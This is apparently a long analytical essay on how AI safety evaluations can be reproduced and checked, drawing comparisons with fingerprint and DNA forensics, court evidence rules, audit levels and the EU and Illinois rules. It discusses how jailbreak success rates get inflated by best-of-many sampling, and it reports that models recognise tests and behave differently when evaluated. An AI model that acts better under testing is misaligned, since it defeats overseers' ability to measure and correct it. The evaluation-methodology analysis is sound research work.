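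The best reply to Drummond is that sharing code helps people find mistakes. Pineau and colleagues concede that published code may be wrong and that writing a new version from the paper's description is valuable, but they point out that checking a result is much easier with the original code. Users do find many problems in public code. *ReproRepo* (2026) collects 7,553 reproducibility problems that they reported in the code of 1,149 papers.

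In the civil war case, a critic who suspects leakage can rerun the original program, get the published score, change only the step that fills gaps in the data, and run it again. If the advantage disappears, the leak caused it. If the first run didn't match the published score, the original researchers could reply that the critic had used different software. The rerun adds little as confirmation and is useful mainly as the baseline for the altered experiment. A match to a couple of decimal places would have been enough here, so the results need not be identical bit for bit.

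A program can match a published number by printing it, so a match alone doesn't show that the result was reproduced. *ReproBridge* (2026), a system for preserving what people learn while reproducing papers, compares new results with the normal variation between runs and has a separate auditor check how each number was produced. Salunkhe and colleagues give an agent no credit if it copies the number from the paper.

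Drummond thought the field had a greater need for a place to argue about results, such as a letters section in its main journal. Sixteen years later, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) asked for something similar in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*. They note that reputable researchers have publicly contested several prominent papers, including one that won an award at ICML in 2022.

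### Comparing attacks on safeguards

Safety testing also produces results that rerun well but mean little. Testers often report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a model to comply. They use it to compare attacks, or to argue that one model is safer than another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the rates being compared often measure different things.

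In one published comparison on a Llama 2 model, a new attack succeeded on 89% of requests and an established one on 31%. The new attack sampled 8 replies under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and a scoring model picked the most harmful-looking one. The established attack got one reply per request. With 392 tries, even a request that works 1% of the time has a 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%, chance of working at least once.

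Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with changes. They found that the chance of success on a single try stayed near 20% under most settings, so most of the apparent gain came from trying many times. They also sent plain harmful requests from another study, with no attack, 50 times each to a small Llama 2 model at a high temperature. At least one reply was harmful for 83% of the requests, while the best of the 17 attack methods in that study had scored 88%. The judges were not identical, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable. The study had compared its attacks with plain requests sent only once. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a new attack scored on its best of many tries should have to beat the much stronger baseline of plain requests sent many times.

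The prompts can also be flawed. The same study included ten "harmful" requests about political activities, and Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of them. A model that answers the other nine may be behaving acceptably.

A judge can create a difference between two equally safe models as well. Suppose an attack really succeeds half the time on both, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. On model A, it catches 76% of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of the safe ones. On model B, it catches 90% but wrongly flags 30%. The measured rates are

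- A: 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = **46%**
- B: 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = **60%**.

All of these numbers could pass an exact replay. But a full replay would have made some of the problems easier to find. It would have returned all 392 replies, not only the winning one, so a critic could have counted how often the first try succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the existing logs were not detailed enough. They also found that authors often leave the success-rate calculation out of their published code.

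### When publishing a test spoils it

Publishing a safety test can change the next model, because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet. If the 400 prompts of a refusal test are online with examples of good refusals, a later model may learn to refuse those prompts in particular. Developers can also cause this problem deliberately by training on a public test to raise the score.

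Suppose a model refuses 88% of harmful requests it has never seen, but 200 of the 400 test prompts were in its training data, and it refuses all of those. It refuses 200 + 176 = 376 prompts, or 94%, and anyone who reruns the test will get the same inflated score. Readers have little chance of spotting the problem from what companies publish. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which found that no major developer adequately reports the overlap between its training data and its tests.

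A model that has never seen a test's prompts can also behave better if it recognises that it is being tested. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the International AI Safety Report 2026 concludes that models now "distinguish between evaluation and deployment contexts" and adjust their behaviour, and that reliable testing before release has become harder. An exact rerun also repeats whatever revealed to the model that it was being tested. Publishing many tests could make this worse by teaching later models what tests look like.

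### Keeping questions back

Testers usually guard against leaked questions by keeping some secret. A tester could write 400 new prompts, publish a random 200 and hold back the rest. If a later model refuses all of the public prompts but only 176 of the secret ones, it has almost certainly learned the public ones. But with 200 prompts in each half, a gap of two percentage points could easily be due to chance.

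The public can then rerun only half of the test. The strict rule requires "a third party", so an auditor with the other half would satisfy it, but everyone else would have to trust the auditor. Secrecy can also hide how a developer got its score. Hicsonmez and colleagues describe image-recognition benchmarks that keep the correct answers on a private server. Some teams improve their results there with extra processing that they don't disclose, and nobody else can reproduce those results.

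Keeping prompts secret is also difficult. If an outside tester sends them to a company's public service, the company could keep them and train on them. To prevent this, the tester needs an agreement that forbids it, or a copy of the model running somewhere the company can't read the requests. Otherwise the tester can't count on the prompts being secret after their first use.

Delaying the release of the prompts gives up less. The tester publishes a hash of the prompts with the score, then releases the prompts later, and the hash proves that nobody swapped them. A replay on the same snapshot is still a fair repeat of the test, because a snapshot with fixed weights can't learn from anything that appears online after its training. The exception is an agent that can search the web, which might find the test while taking it. But the public can't replay anything before the release, while people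 are deciding whether to use the model.

Once the prompts are published, they are much less useful for testing new models, so the tester has to write more. Salunkhe and colleagues designed their benchmark so that they can rebuild it every year from new conference papers. But if each model is tested on different prompts, a rise from 90% to 94% may only mean that the new prompts were easier. The tester can run both the old and new models on the new prompts before publishing them, if the developer has kept a snapshot of the old one.

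Secret prompts prevent a model from remembering a particular question, but they do less to stop it from recognizing a test, because an artificial scenario may look like one even to a model that has never seen it. Testers can make scenarios more realistic, for instance by basing them on tasks that customers have given the model. However, the most realistic material is also the hardest to publish, because it contains customers' private information.

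## How has forensic science handled evidence that varies?

A judge in a criminal trial has to decide whether the jury may hear a piece of evidence, while a machine-learning conference can publish a result that nobody has rerun and let readers judge it. Courts therefore have much more experience with rules of admissibility. A lot of forensic evidence varies: an examiner may judge the same two fingerprints differently on another day, and some DNA software produces a new number each time an analyst runs it. US courts admit both kinds of evidence. Judges apply official tests of whether a method is reliable, and none of these tests requires an identical result on a second run.

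### What US courts ask of an expert

For most of the twentieth century, US courts followed *Frye* (1923), which admits a scientific method if experts in the field generally accept it. Some states still do. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to examine the method themselves and suggested five considerations:

- whether anyone can test the method, and whether anyone has
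- whether it has gone through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate
- whether there are standards that control how people use it
- whether scientists in the field generally accept it.

The Court meant these as a flexible guide, so a method can do badly on one of them and still be admissible.

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now requires the side that calls an expert to show that the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. A 2023 amendment made explicit that the judge must find each of these more likely than not to be true. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the panel that drafts changes to the federal rules, explains that many courts had been treating the requirements as questions of weight, admitting the evidence and leaving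 the jury to decide whether the method worked.

An expert whose method is wrong 1% of the time can testify under these tests, and the other side can tell the jury about the 1%. A rule that accepts only evidence others can rerun exactly ignores error rates, so it would admit a method that is often wrong if its results repeat exactly, and exclude one that is nearly always right if its results vary a little.

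### Measuring how often examiners are wrong

In 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists who advised Barack Obama, reviewed methods in which an examiner compares patterns by eye, such as fingerprints or marks on bullets. *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* (Khan and Carriquiry, 2023) summarises PCAST's main demand as experimental evidence that a method is accurate, repeatable and reproducible. PCAST called a method repeatable if an examiner usually reaches the same conclusion about the same item twice, and reproducible if different examiners usually agree.

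PCAST recommended black-box studies to measure all three. Researchers take pairs of samples whose origins they know, ask examiners which pairs match, and count the mistakes. The researchers don't need to know how the examiners reason, which is useful because examiners often can't fully explain it.

The best-known study of this kind tested fingerprint examiners. In its first part, 169 examiners each compared about 100 pairs of prints, chosen to be challenging. Among prints they judged good enough to support an identification, they wrongly matched 0.1% of the pairs from different fingers. They wrongly excluded 7.5% of the pairs from the same finger, and 85% of the examiners made at least one such error.

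In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues retested 72 of these examiners about seven months later. They gave each examiner 25 pairs that the examiner had already judged, without saying so. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions, and most of the changed decisions became "inconclusive". Overall, decisions changed on 10.0% of the pairs from the same finger and 14.1% of the pairs from different fingers, slightly more often than verdicts changed for the least stable LLM judge in Ayyagari's study.

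Examiners also disagreed with one another. At least 90% of them agreed on only 73% of same-finger pairs when choosing between an identification and "inconclusive", and on 56% of different-finger pairs when choosing between an exclusion and "inconclusive". Most of the disagreement was about whether the prints contained enough information to decide, and it was concentrated in certain borderline pairs.

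The results on false matches are the most useful for judging the strict rule. No two examiners had made the same false match, and when the researchers gave four of them back to the examiners responsible, nobody repeated the mistake. With only four cases, the true repeat rate could be as high as about 50%. But a second look seems to catch many of these errors because it can produce a different result. A deterministic program would have repeated every false match on every rerun. False exclusions recurred more often, with examiners repeating 30% of them.

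Human examiners can't repeat a comparison exactly, so a rule requiring exact reruns would exclude all fingerprint comparisons. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology judged fingerprint comparison valid, though with a higher rate of false matches than jurors were likely to expect. It was harsher on firearms examination, for which it found only one suitable study.

### Objections from both sides

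The US Department of Justice rejected much of this. In a 2021 statement, it disputed that black-box studies are the only way to validate a method or measure its error rate. Many judges continued to admit firearms evidence, though some limited what examiners could say. In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), Maryland's highest court ruled 4–3 that an examiner should not have told the jury, without qualification, that bullets came from the defendant's gun. The examiner could still have testified that the marks were consistent with it. A rule that AI safety claims rest only on evidence others can rerun exactly would not allow this kind of compromise between admitting evidence and excluding it.

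Statisticians have the opposite complaint, that the black-box studies make examiners look too accurate. Khan and Carriquiry point out that nearly all of these studies count "inconclusive" as a correct answer. Suppose examiners compare 1,000 pairs from different sources, wrongly match 4, correctly exclude 600 and call 396 inconclusive. The error rate is 0.4% if the inconclusive answers count as correct and 0.66% if they are left out. If the examiners had to choose and got a tenth of the 396 wrong, the rate would be about 4.4%.

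Many examiners also don't finish these studies. In one on palm prints, 44% of the examiners who agreed to take part answered none of the questions used to calculate the false-match rate, and the rest skipped 37% of theirs. People probably skip hard questions more often than easy ones. Khan and Carriquiry calculate that error rates reported as low as 0.4% could be at least 8.4%, or over 28% if inconclusive answers count as missing. They don't present either figure as the true rate, because a better estimate would require data that researchers seldom release.

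Anyone with the full data could recalculate the 0.4% and get exactly the same figure, but it would still be too low because some answers were never given.

### Software that rolls dice

The closest parallel to a sampled AI test is the software that laboratories use to interpret mixtures of DNA. A DNA profile records the two genetic variants, called alleles, that a person has at each of about 20 places in the genome. The laboratory's equipment shows each allele as a peak on a chart, and more DNA makes a taller peak. If several people have touched a gun, their peaks overlap. If they left very little DNA, some alleles may not show up, and a few stray peaks may not come from anyone's DNA.

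Programs such as STRmix and TrueAllele summarise the evidence as a likelihood ratio (LR), which is how many times more probable the peaks are if the suspect contributed to the mixture than if some unknown person did instead. Gill, Benschop and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems*, give the formula:

LR = Σ *w*ⱼ P(*S*ⱼ | *H*₁) / Σ *w*ⱼ P(*S*ⱼ | *H*₂).

Each *S*ⱼ is a possible set of genotypes for the contributors. Its weight, *w*ⱼ, is the probability of the observed peaks if that set is correct. *H*₁ is the hypothesis that the suspect contributed, and *H*₂ is that someone else did.

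A simple example uses one place in the genome and a mixture with only one unknown contributor. The program gives three possible genotypes for this person relative weights of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. In the general population, 5%, 2% and 3% of people have these genotypes. The suspect has the first one. If the suspect contributed, only that genotype is possible, so the top of the likelihood ratio is 0.80. If a random person contributed, any of the three is possible, so the bottom is the sum of each weight times its population frequency, or 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.0445. The likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.0445, or about 18.

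Finding the weights is the hard part. They depend on things that nobody knows, such as how much DNA each person left and how badly it has degraded, and there are far too many possibilities to try them all. Several programs therefore use a method called Markov chain Monte Carlo:

1. The program starts with a guess about the unknown quantities and the genotypes.
2. It proposes a small random change.
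3. If the change explains the peaks better, the program accepts it. If not, the program sometimes accepts it anyway, so that it doesn't get stuck.
4. It repeats this many thousands of times. The share of the time it spends on each set of genotypes is its estimate of that set's relative weight.

The seed determines the path, so a run with a different seed spends slightly different amounts of time on each set. If the second run's weights are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the likelihood ratio falls from about 18.0 to 16.7. The program multiplies the ratios from all the places, so if 20 of them shifted this much in the same direction, the overall ratio would change by a factor of about 4.5. Usually some ratios rise and others fall, so the overall ratio changes less.

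*A collaborative study on the precision of the Markov chain Monte Carlo* (Riman, Bright and colleagues, 2024) separated the effects of the seed and the computer. Laboratories at NIST, the FBI and New Zealand's Institute of Environmental Science and Research (ESR) analysed the same files with the same software version and settings, but with different seeds and computers. The likelihood ratios varied from run to run, but the choice of computer contributed nothing to the variation. In this respect, DNA software should be much easier to replay than a language model, which can give different results on different types of GPU.

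Susik, Schönborn and Sbalzarini (2022) write in *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with strict convergence criteria reduces run-to-run variability* that running the software twice on the same case, with default settings but different seeds, can change the likelihood ratio tenfold. They add that courts are often unaware of this, because expert witnesses usually report a single number.

Whether a tenfold difference in the likelihood ratio matters depends on the case. Suppose the other evidence puts the odds that the suspect contributed to the sample at 1 to 1,000. A likelihood ratio of 3,000 raises them to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%, but a ratio of 300 gives only 23%. European guidelines would describe the first ratio as "strong support" and the second as "moderately strong support". If the ratio is a billion, a tenfold drop still leaves odds of 100,000 to 1 and is unlikely to change anyone's decision.

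### Fixing the seed or fixing the calculation

A laboratory could remove this variation by using the same seed every time. The program would then print the same ratio on every run, which would satisfy the strict rule. But the ratio would be no more accurate, and the defence would be less likely to learn that another seed could have given a ratio a tenth as large.

Susik and colleagues chose to improve the calculation instead. They argue that most of the variation comes from stopping the simulation too early. A standard check is to run several simulations from different starting points and compare the spread within each one to the spread of all of them pooled. If every simulation has covered the full range of possibilities, the ratio of the two should be close to 1. By default, STRmix runs for a set number of steps and then reports a similar ratio, so the analyst can continue the run if it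 is above 1.2. But a check on quantities such as the amount of DNA can pass while the genotype weights are still changing.

Their program adds up the possible genotypes directly instead of sampling them, so the check covers everything the program still samples. It also uses a more efficient random step and runs until the ratio is at most 1.05. These changes reduced the variation between runs about tenfold without slowing the program. A mixture from three people took less than seven minutes on an ordinary computer.

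### Same sample, different program

Thompson (2023), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, examines a federal criminal case in which two laboratories analysed the same item with different programs. STRmix reported a likelihood ratio of 24 in favour of the hypothesis that a particular person had *not* contributed DNA to the item. TrueAllele's ratio for the same hypothesis was between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the reference population. Both results favoured exclusion, but STRmix's was fairly weak evidence and TrueAllele's was overwhelming.

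Thompson went through the profile place by place and traced the gap to modelling choices. For example, the programs differed in how tall a peak had to be to count and in their estimates of how much DNA each person had contributed. TrueAllele also used an improvised procedure to assign the ratio at some places. Fixing both programs' random seeds would have made each result repeatable, but it would not have brought the two results closer together.

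In *New York v. Hillary*, a murder case, the programs may even have supported opposite conclusions. Gill and colleagues put STRmix's ratio at about 100,000 in favour of the defendant having contributed, and think TrueAllele's was plausibly just below 1, which would weigh slightly against it. Nobody knows which result was closer to the truth. In 2016, the judge excluded the STRmix result because the state police laboratory had not done its own validation of the program, and later acquitted Hillary.

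People add further variation through the choices they make before the software runs. Gill and colleagues describe a study in which 173 responses came back for one sample analysed with STRmix. Nine wrongly excluded a true contributor because the analyst had assumed one person too few. The rest ranged from about 20,000 to 4 million, mostly because of settings in another program that reads the peaks. An older program, LRmix, produced much larger differences on another sample. Here is how far apart the highest and lowest ratios were in each comparison:

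| What differed | Highest ratio divided by lowest |
|---|---|
| Computer only | 1 |
| Seed only, default settings | up to about 10 |
| Laboratory, with STRmix, first sample | about 13 |
| Laboratory, with STRmix, second sample | about 200, leaving out the false exclusions |
| Program, in Thompson's case | about 50,000 to 700,000 |
| Laboratory, with LRmix | about 120 billion |

The rows come from different samples, so they are only roughly comparable. But a fixed seed removes only the variation in the second row, and the biggest differences come from choices that an exact rerun would repeat.

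Some scientists have proposed running several programs and reporting the most cautious likelihood ratio, or "inconclusive" if some ratios support the person being a contributor and others oppose it. Gill and colleagues think this is rational but would rather find out why the programs' results differ. They also describe a better check of whether the ratios are accurate, in which the analyst runs the software on people known not to have contributed. A ratio above *x* should turn up for at most 1 in *x* of them, so if more than about 1 in 1,000 get a ratio above 1,000, the program's ratios are too high. This test works however much the output varies, and an exact rerun can't replace it.

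### Reading the source code

A defendant who wants to know why a program produced a certain number may need to see its code. In *State v. Pickett*, a New Jersey murder case, prosecutors relied on TrueAllele, a DNA analysis program. Its maker, Cybergenetics, treated the roughly 170,000 lines of source code as a trade secret and offered the defence only a tightly restricted inspection. The prosecution argued that published validation studies were enough to show that the program worked. In 2021, an appeals court disagreed and ordered the company to give the defence the code under a protective order. The defence's experts could then study the code, without making it public, to challenge the program's reliability before trial.

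In 2016, a federal judge ordered the release of the code for a DNA program developed by New York City. A defence expert found that the program discarded some of the data in certain cases, a step the published descriptions didn't mention. The program would have discarded the same data if someone had rerun it.

The ruling shows that secrecy doesn't have to prevent outside checks, and a trusted auditor could examine a secret AI model under similar terms. But the auditor would learn less, because they couldn't work out a language model's behaviour from the billions of numbers in its weights the way a programmer can read source code and see that it discards data.

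### AI evidence in court

One court has come close to applying the strict rule to a chatbot. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York trust dispute, an expert used Microsoft Copilot to check a calculation of what an investment would have been worth. The judge put the same question to Copilot on three court computers and got three answers, from about $948,000 to just over $951,000. The judge considered the fact that the answers varied at all a reason to doubt Copilot's reliability.

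The answers were only about 0.3% apart, which could easily be acceptable in an estimate of damages. A better reason for doubt was that the expert couldn't remember what he had asked Copilot or explain how it reached its answer. According to an article in the meeting papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025), this court applied the *Frye* test, as did a Washington State court that excluded an AI-enhanced video in *Puloka*. Neither court found evidence that experts generally accept AI-generated evidence.

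In federal courts, Rule 702 covers an expert who relies on AI, but it doesn't clearly apply when a lawyer submits the output directly or when it comes in through a technician who only ran the system. Proposed Rule 707 would fill this gap. The first version applied Rule 702's requirements to any "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. According to the law firm Proskauer, the public could comment on it from August 2025 to February 2026. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad, and some thought there was no problem to solve yet.

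The committee redrafted the rule in May 2026. The new version covers only artificial intelligence and keeps the four requirements. An expert would normally have to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though in exceptional cases a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The side offering the evidence would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

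An explanatory note says judges should usually consider which records the system keeps and deletes, whether its output "can be reproduced or audited", whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances like those of the case, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing side have access to it. The draft therefore treats reproducibility as one sign of reliability among several. It would allow evidence from a system that nobody can explain, if an expert can describe how it was trained and show that it has a low error rate. The note adds that authenticating a computer's output doesn't make it reliable, much as a signed transcript doesn't make a safety test valid.

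None of this is law. The committee kept the new draft for further study instead of releasing it for comment, and its parent committee agreed in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

The committee planned to consult technology experts at its autumn meeting about Rule 707 and a separate draft on deepfakes. In October, OpenAI and Meta warned that deepfakes could cause trouble for the courts, but IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported that only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had faced a challenge to evidence as a possible deepfake. The project seems to have slowed since then. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" it.

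The law professor Jeffrey Bellin has proposed another solution, summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). Witnesses generally can't testify about what another person told them, because that is hearsay. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to include what an AI told them. Judges could then use the existing exceptions to help decide which AI statements to admit. The committee had thought hearsay rules a poor fit, because the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine whoever made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

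### How far the comparison goes

Forensic science offers AI testers a good model for measuring error. Forensic researchers collect samples whose true origin they know, let the method vary as it does in practice, and count how often it is wrong. AI testers can do the same with an LLM judge if people have labelled some of the transcripts. Measuring error is much harder for a claim such as "this model would not help someone make a weapon", because nobody has a set of models for which the true answer is known.

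Forensic methods change slowly. A laboratory can validate one version of STRmix, use it for years, and validate the next version before switching to it. AI developers replace their models much more often, and a new system prompt can change how often a model refuses requests even when the model itself stays the same. By the time researchers finish a thorough study of one model's error rate, most customers may be using another.

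In criminal trials, the defence also has a reason to challenge the evidence. In *Pickett*, the defence had a strong reason to look for faults in TrueAllele, and the court could order the company to cooperate. A developer that publishes a refusal rate usually faces no opponent with that motive and no court with that power.

Unlike a DNA sample, a fingerprint examiner or a language model may behave differently because someone is testing them. The examiners in the black-box studies knew that they were taking part in research. Houston's forensic laboratory deals with this problem by mixing made-up cases into its examiners' ordinary work. AI testers could similarly mix test requests with real ones, but this would work only if the model couldn't tell them apart.

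## Which rules short of exact replay are on offer?

With no court to decide whether a company's safety evidence is good enough, researchers and legislators have suggested several rules that accept some evidence nobody can rerun exactly. One limits a developer's claims to what outsiders were able to examine. Another requires testers to measure and publish their error rates, and a third relies on qualified auditors to examine what the public can't see.

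### Claiming no more than outsiders can examine

Vishwarupe and colleagues compare several kinds of claim to show that the most consequential safety claims are often the hardest to check. Outsiders can usually get the code, weights and test set behind results on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. Developers tend to publish only a summary score for safety tests, and only a prose description for red-team exercises about weapons. The conclusion that a model poses little risk to society is the one that matters most to governments, and it usually comes with no method that a reader can trace.

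The ranking is their own judgement, though it draws on two published indices of company transparency. In one, companies averaged 40 out of 100 in 2025. Some of the pattern is unavoidable, because a good test of whether a model can help build a weapon is dangerous to publish. But this danger doesn't explain why developers leave out error bars or the reasons for a threshold.

One proposal would set new rules for any NeurIPS paper arguing that an advanced model is safe enough to release, falls below a danger threshold or has adequate safeguards. A benchmark score on its own would not count as a safety claim. A model would count as advanced if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. A smaller model would also count if the paper reported testing it for weapons assistance, autonomous hacking, self-replication or strategic deception. The test result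 wouldn't matter, so authors couldn't avoid the rules by reporting that they found nothing.

Authors would have to submit a claim inventory, which lists every safety claim in the paper and the material needed to check it. For each claim, they would state which version of the model they tested, whether they tested it offline or in live use, which filters and monitors were running, and what uncertainty remains. They would also assign the claim to one of three tiers:

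- In the public tier, which is the default, authors release the prompts, code, scoring rubric and model version, with instructions "sufficient to rerun the claim". The claim then gets full support.
- In the controlled tier, publication would create a real risk, so a confidential panel or an approved auditor examines the material instead. The public sees a summary and the reasons for secrecy. This gives the claim strong but qualified support.
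- In the restricted tier, even confidential review is impossible. Authors can mention the result as context, but they can't use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or ready for release.

Even the public tier is less demanding than the strict rule, because it doesn't require the weights or identical outputs.

In an invented example of the controlled tier, researchers claim in a paper that a model called Frontier-7B stays below a threshold for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Their evidence is a set of 2,400 secret prompts scored by LLM judges. The panel receives the prompts, the judges' instructions, the score on each prompt, and access to the model. It finds the claim adequately supported within its stated scope, but lists three weaknesses. The LLM judges' scores differed from those of most human raters on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample,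 and the researchers hadn't allowed for this when comparing the model's score with the threshold. They also hadn't tested the model as an agent or checked whether it recognised that it was being tested.

If the 8% held for all 2,400 prompts, about 190 verdicts would be in doubt. That could easily matter if the score was close to the threshold.

### Objections to the tiers

The most obvious objection is that some test material is too dangerous to share. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that neither of the lower tiers requires publication. Medical ethics boards already review private patient data, and security teams examine software flaws before anyone announces them. Vishwarupe and colleagues think authors should make a weaker claim if not even a small trusted group can look at the evidence. This seems logically right to me, but it means some true and important claims would have to stay weak.

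A second worry is that companies will capture the reviewers or that reviewers will leak secrets. Few people are qualified to do the reviews, and many of them have ties to the companies. The proposal would limit panel members to three-year terms, exclude anyone who had written a paper with the authors in the previous five years, ban local copies and log all access. Government institutes and other specialist organisations would host the reviews, and the conference would assign the host so that authors couldn't pick a lenient one. These precautions are sensible, but each exclusion also shrinks the already small pool of qualified reviewers.

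Companies might also publish elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that companies want the legitimacy of peer review, and that readers can learn something about a claim when a company refuses to show the evidence even in confidence. This is their least convincing reply, because the Claude Mythos Preview documents they use as an example came from the company and outside evaluators, not from a conference, so a NeurIPS rule wouldn't have applied to them.

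In the scheme's first year, authors would only fill in the inventory, and ordinary reviewers would check that it was present and made sense. The confidential panel would begin in the second year with at most five papers per round, which would take an estimated 200–300 hours of reviewers' time.

### Publishing the error rate

A rule could follow the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and require an estimate of how often a method is wrong, instead of limiting claims by access. A judge-scored test would then need human labels, and a probe would need results on kinds of deception that weren't in its training data. For a red team, the nearest equivalent to an error rate is the share of planted flaws it finds.

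*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a reporting standard for benchmark tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. Under the standard, a report should give the "exact model version(s) tested", the number of questions and runs, and a measure of uncertainty. If people scored the answers, the report should say how often they agreed. If a model scored them, it should say whether anyone compared the model's scores with those of people or other judges. The developer should also state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and whether it registered those criteria in advance.

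"Exact" in that phrase refers only to the model version, and the standard does not require matching outputs. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that even a detailed report may not let outsiders replicate every result, since the model or the test may be private. If details are too dangerous to publish, they want the developer to share them with an independent body, such as a government safety institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

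The details matter because small changes to a test can alter what it measures. McCaslin and colleagues mention that OpenAI converted a published biology benchmark from multiple-choice to open-ended questions for its report on the model o3. This made the test harder and more realistic, but outsiders can understand such a change only if the developer documents it well.

The standard covers only reporting, so a developer could meet every item with a poor but honestly described test. A rule based on error rates also can't cover claims with no known right answers, such as the claim that a model would never help someone build a weapon.

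### Four levels of audit

A reader who can't check the evidence could rely on someone who has. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much an audit can establish. Each level gives the auditor deeper access. At AAL-1 the auditor mostly sends requests to the model and reads the replies. AAL-2 adds grey-box access, which *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes as a limited view of the internals, such as activations or token probabilities. An auditor would need at least this much access to apply a probe.

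| Level | What the auditor gets | Example of a conclusion | What the audit could miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks or months; several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; written statements from the company | In three weeks, the auditor found no evidence that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
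| AAL-2 | Months; a partial view of the internals; samples of test logs; staff interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release rule | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Years; full access to every model; records of all major computing use | The company has run no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
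| AAL-4 | Continuous access; tamper-evident logs; hardware inspections and surprise visits | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 for all leading developers and say the most advanced ones should reach AAL-2 soon. In January 2026, they considered the top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, out of reach, but thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if companies and governments invested enough. METR's study of Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, though it wasn't about the safety of a particular release.

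They want audits to be reproducible, by which they mean that the auditor should record the procedures, evidence and reasoning well enough for a second auditor to repeat the approach and verify the results. They also defend loosely structured red teaming because it can find failures that a standard procedure would miss.

An audit also covers things that no test run can show. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", where an auditor is right about one part of a company and wrong about the whole. For example, the auditor might test a well-protected public model while staff use a riskier internal version with more permissions. Or the company might change a filter after the audit, which could make the conclusions out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each audit to state its assumptions and expire automatically when any of them stops being true.

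The main weakness is that an auditor that wants the company to hire it again has a reason to be lenient, even if its fee doesn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues note that letting companies choose their auditors has repeatedly caused trouble in other industries, and they wanted progress towards other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026.

### What the law requires

The European Union has the most detailed requirements. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety and Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI that applies to developers of the most advanced models. Companies that sign the code must make their main safety tests reproducible, which the glossary defines as getting "consistent" results from the same data, code and conditions. The definition closely resembles the National Academies' and doesn't mention identical outputs.

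A company can demonstrate reproducibility by having independent experts reproduce the test, giving the EU's AI Office enough data and code, or using publicly available tools. The code also suggests "re-running model evaluations multiple times under different conditions" as a way to show that a result is sound. An exact replay wouldn't do this, since it keeps every condition the same.

Several other provisions would help a checker. Companies must bring in independent evaluators unless the model is no riskier than an existing safe one or they have searched and found nobody qualified. Companies may not store or analyse the evaluators' prompts without permission, which helps keep private tests from leaking. They must also keep descriptions of their tests for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. However, they don't have to keep the model's weights, so someone with the full file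 years later might have no model to run.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the code is voluntary. Companies can show in other ways that they comply with the underlying law, the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's enforcement powers over these models began only on August 2, 2026.

Illinois has gone furthest in the United States. In July 2026 it became the third state, after California and New York, to regulate large AI developers, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies its audit requirement as the main addition to what the other two require. From January 2028, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million and a model above a set size must hire a third party each year for an "independent audit of compliance". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial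 Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer can require the auditor to work on site and can restrict copying and note-taking.

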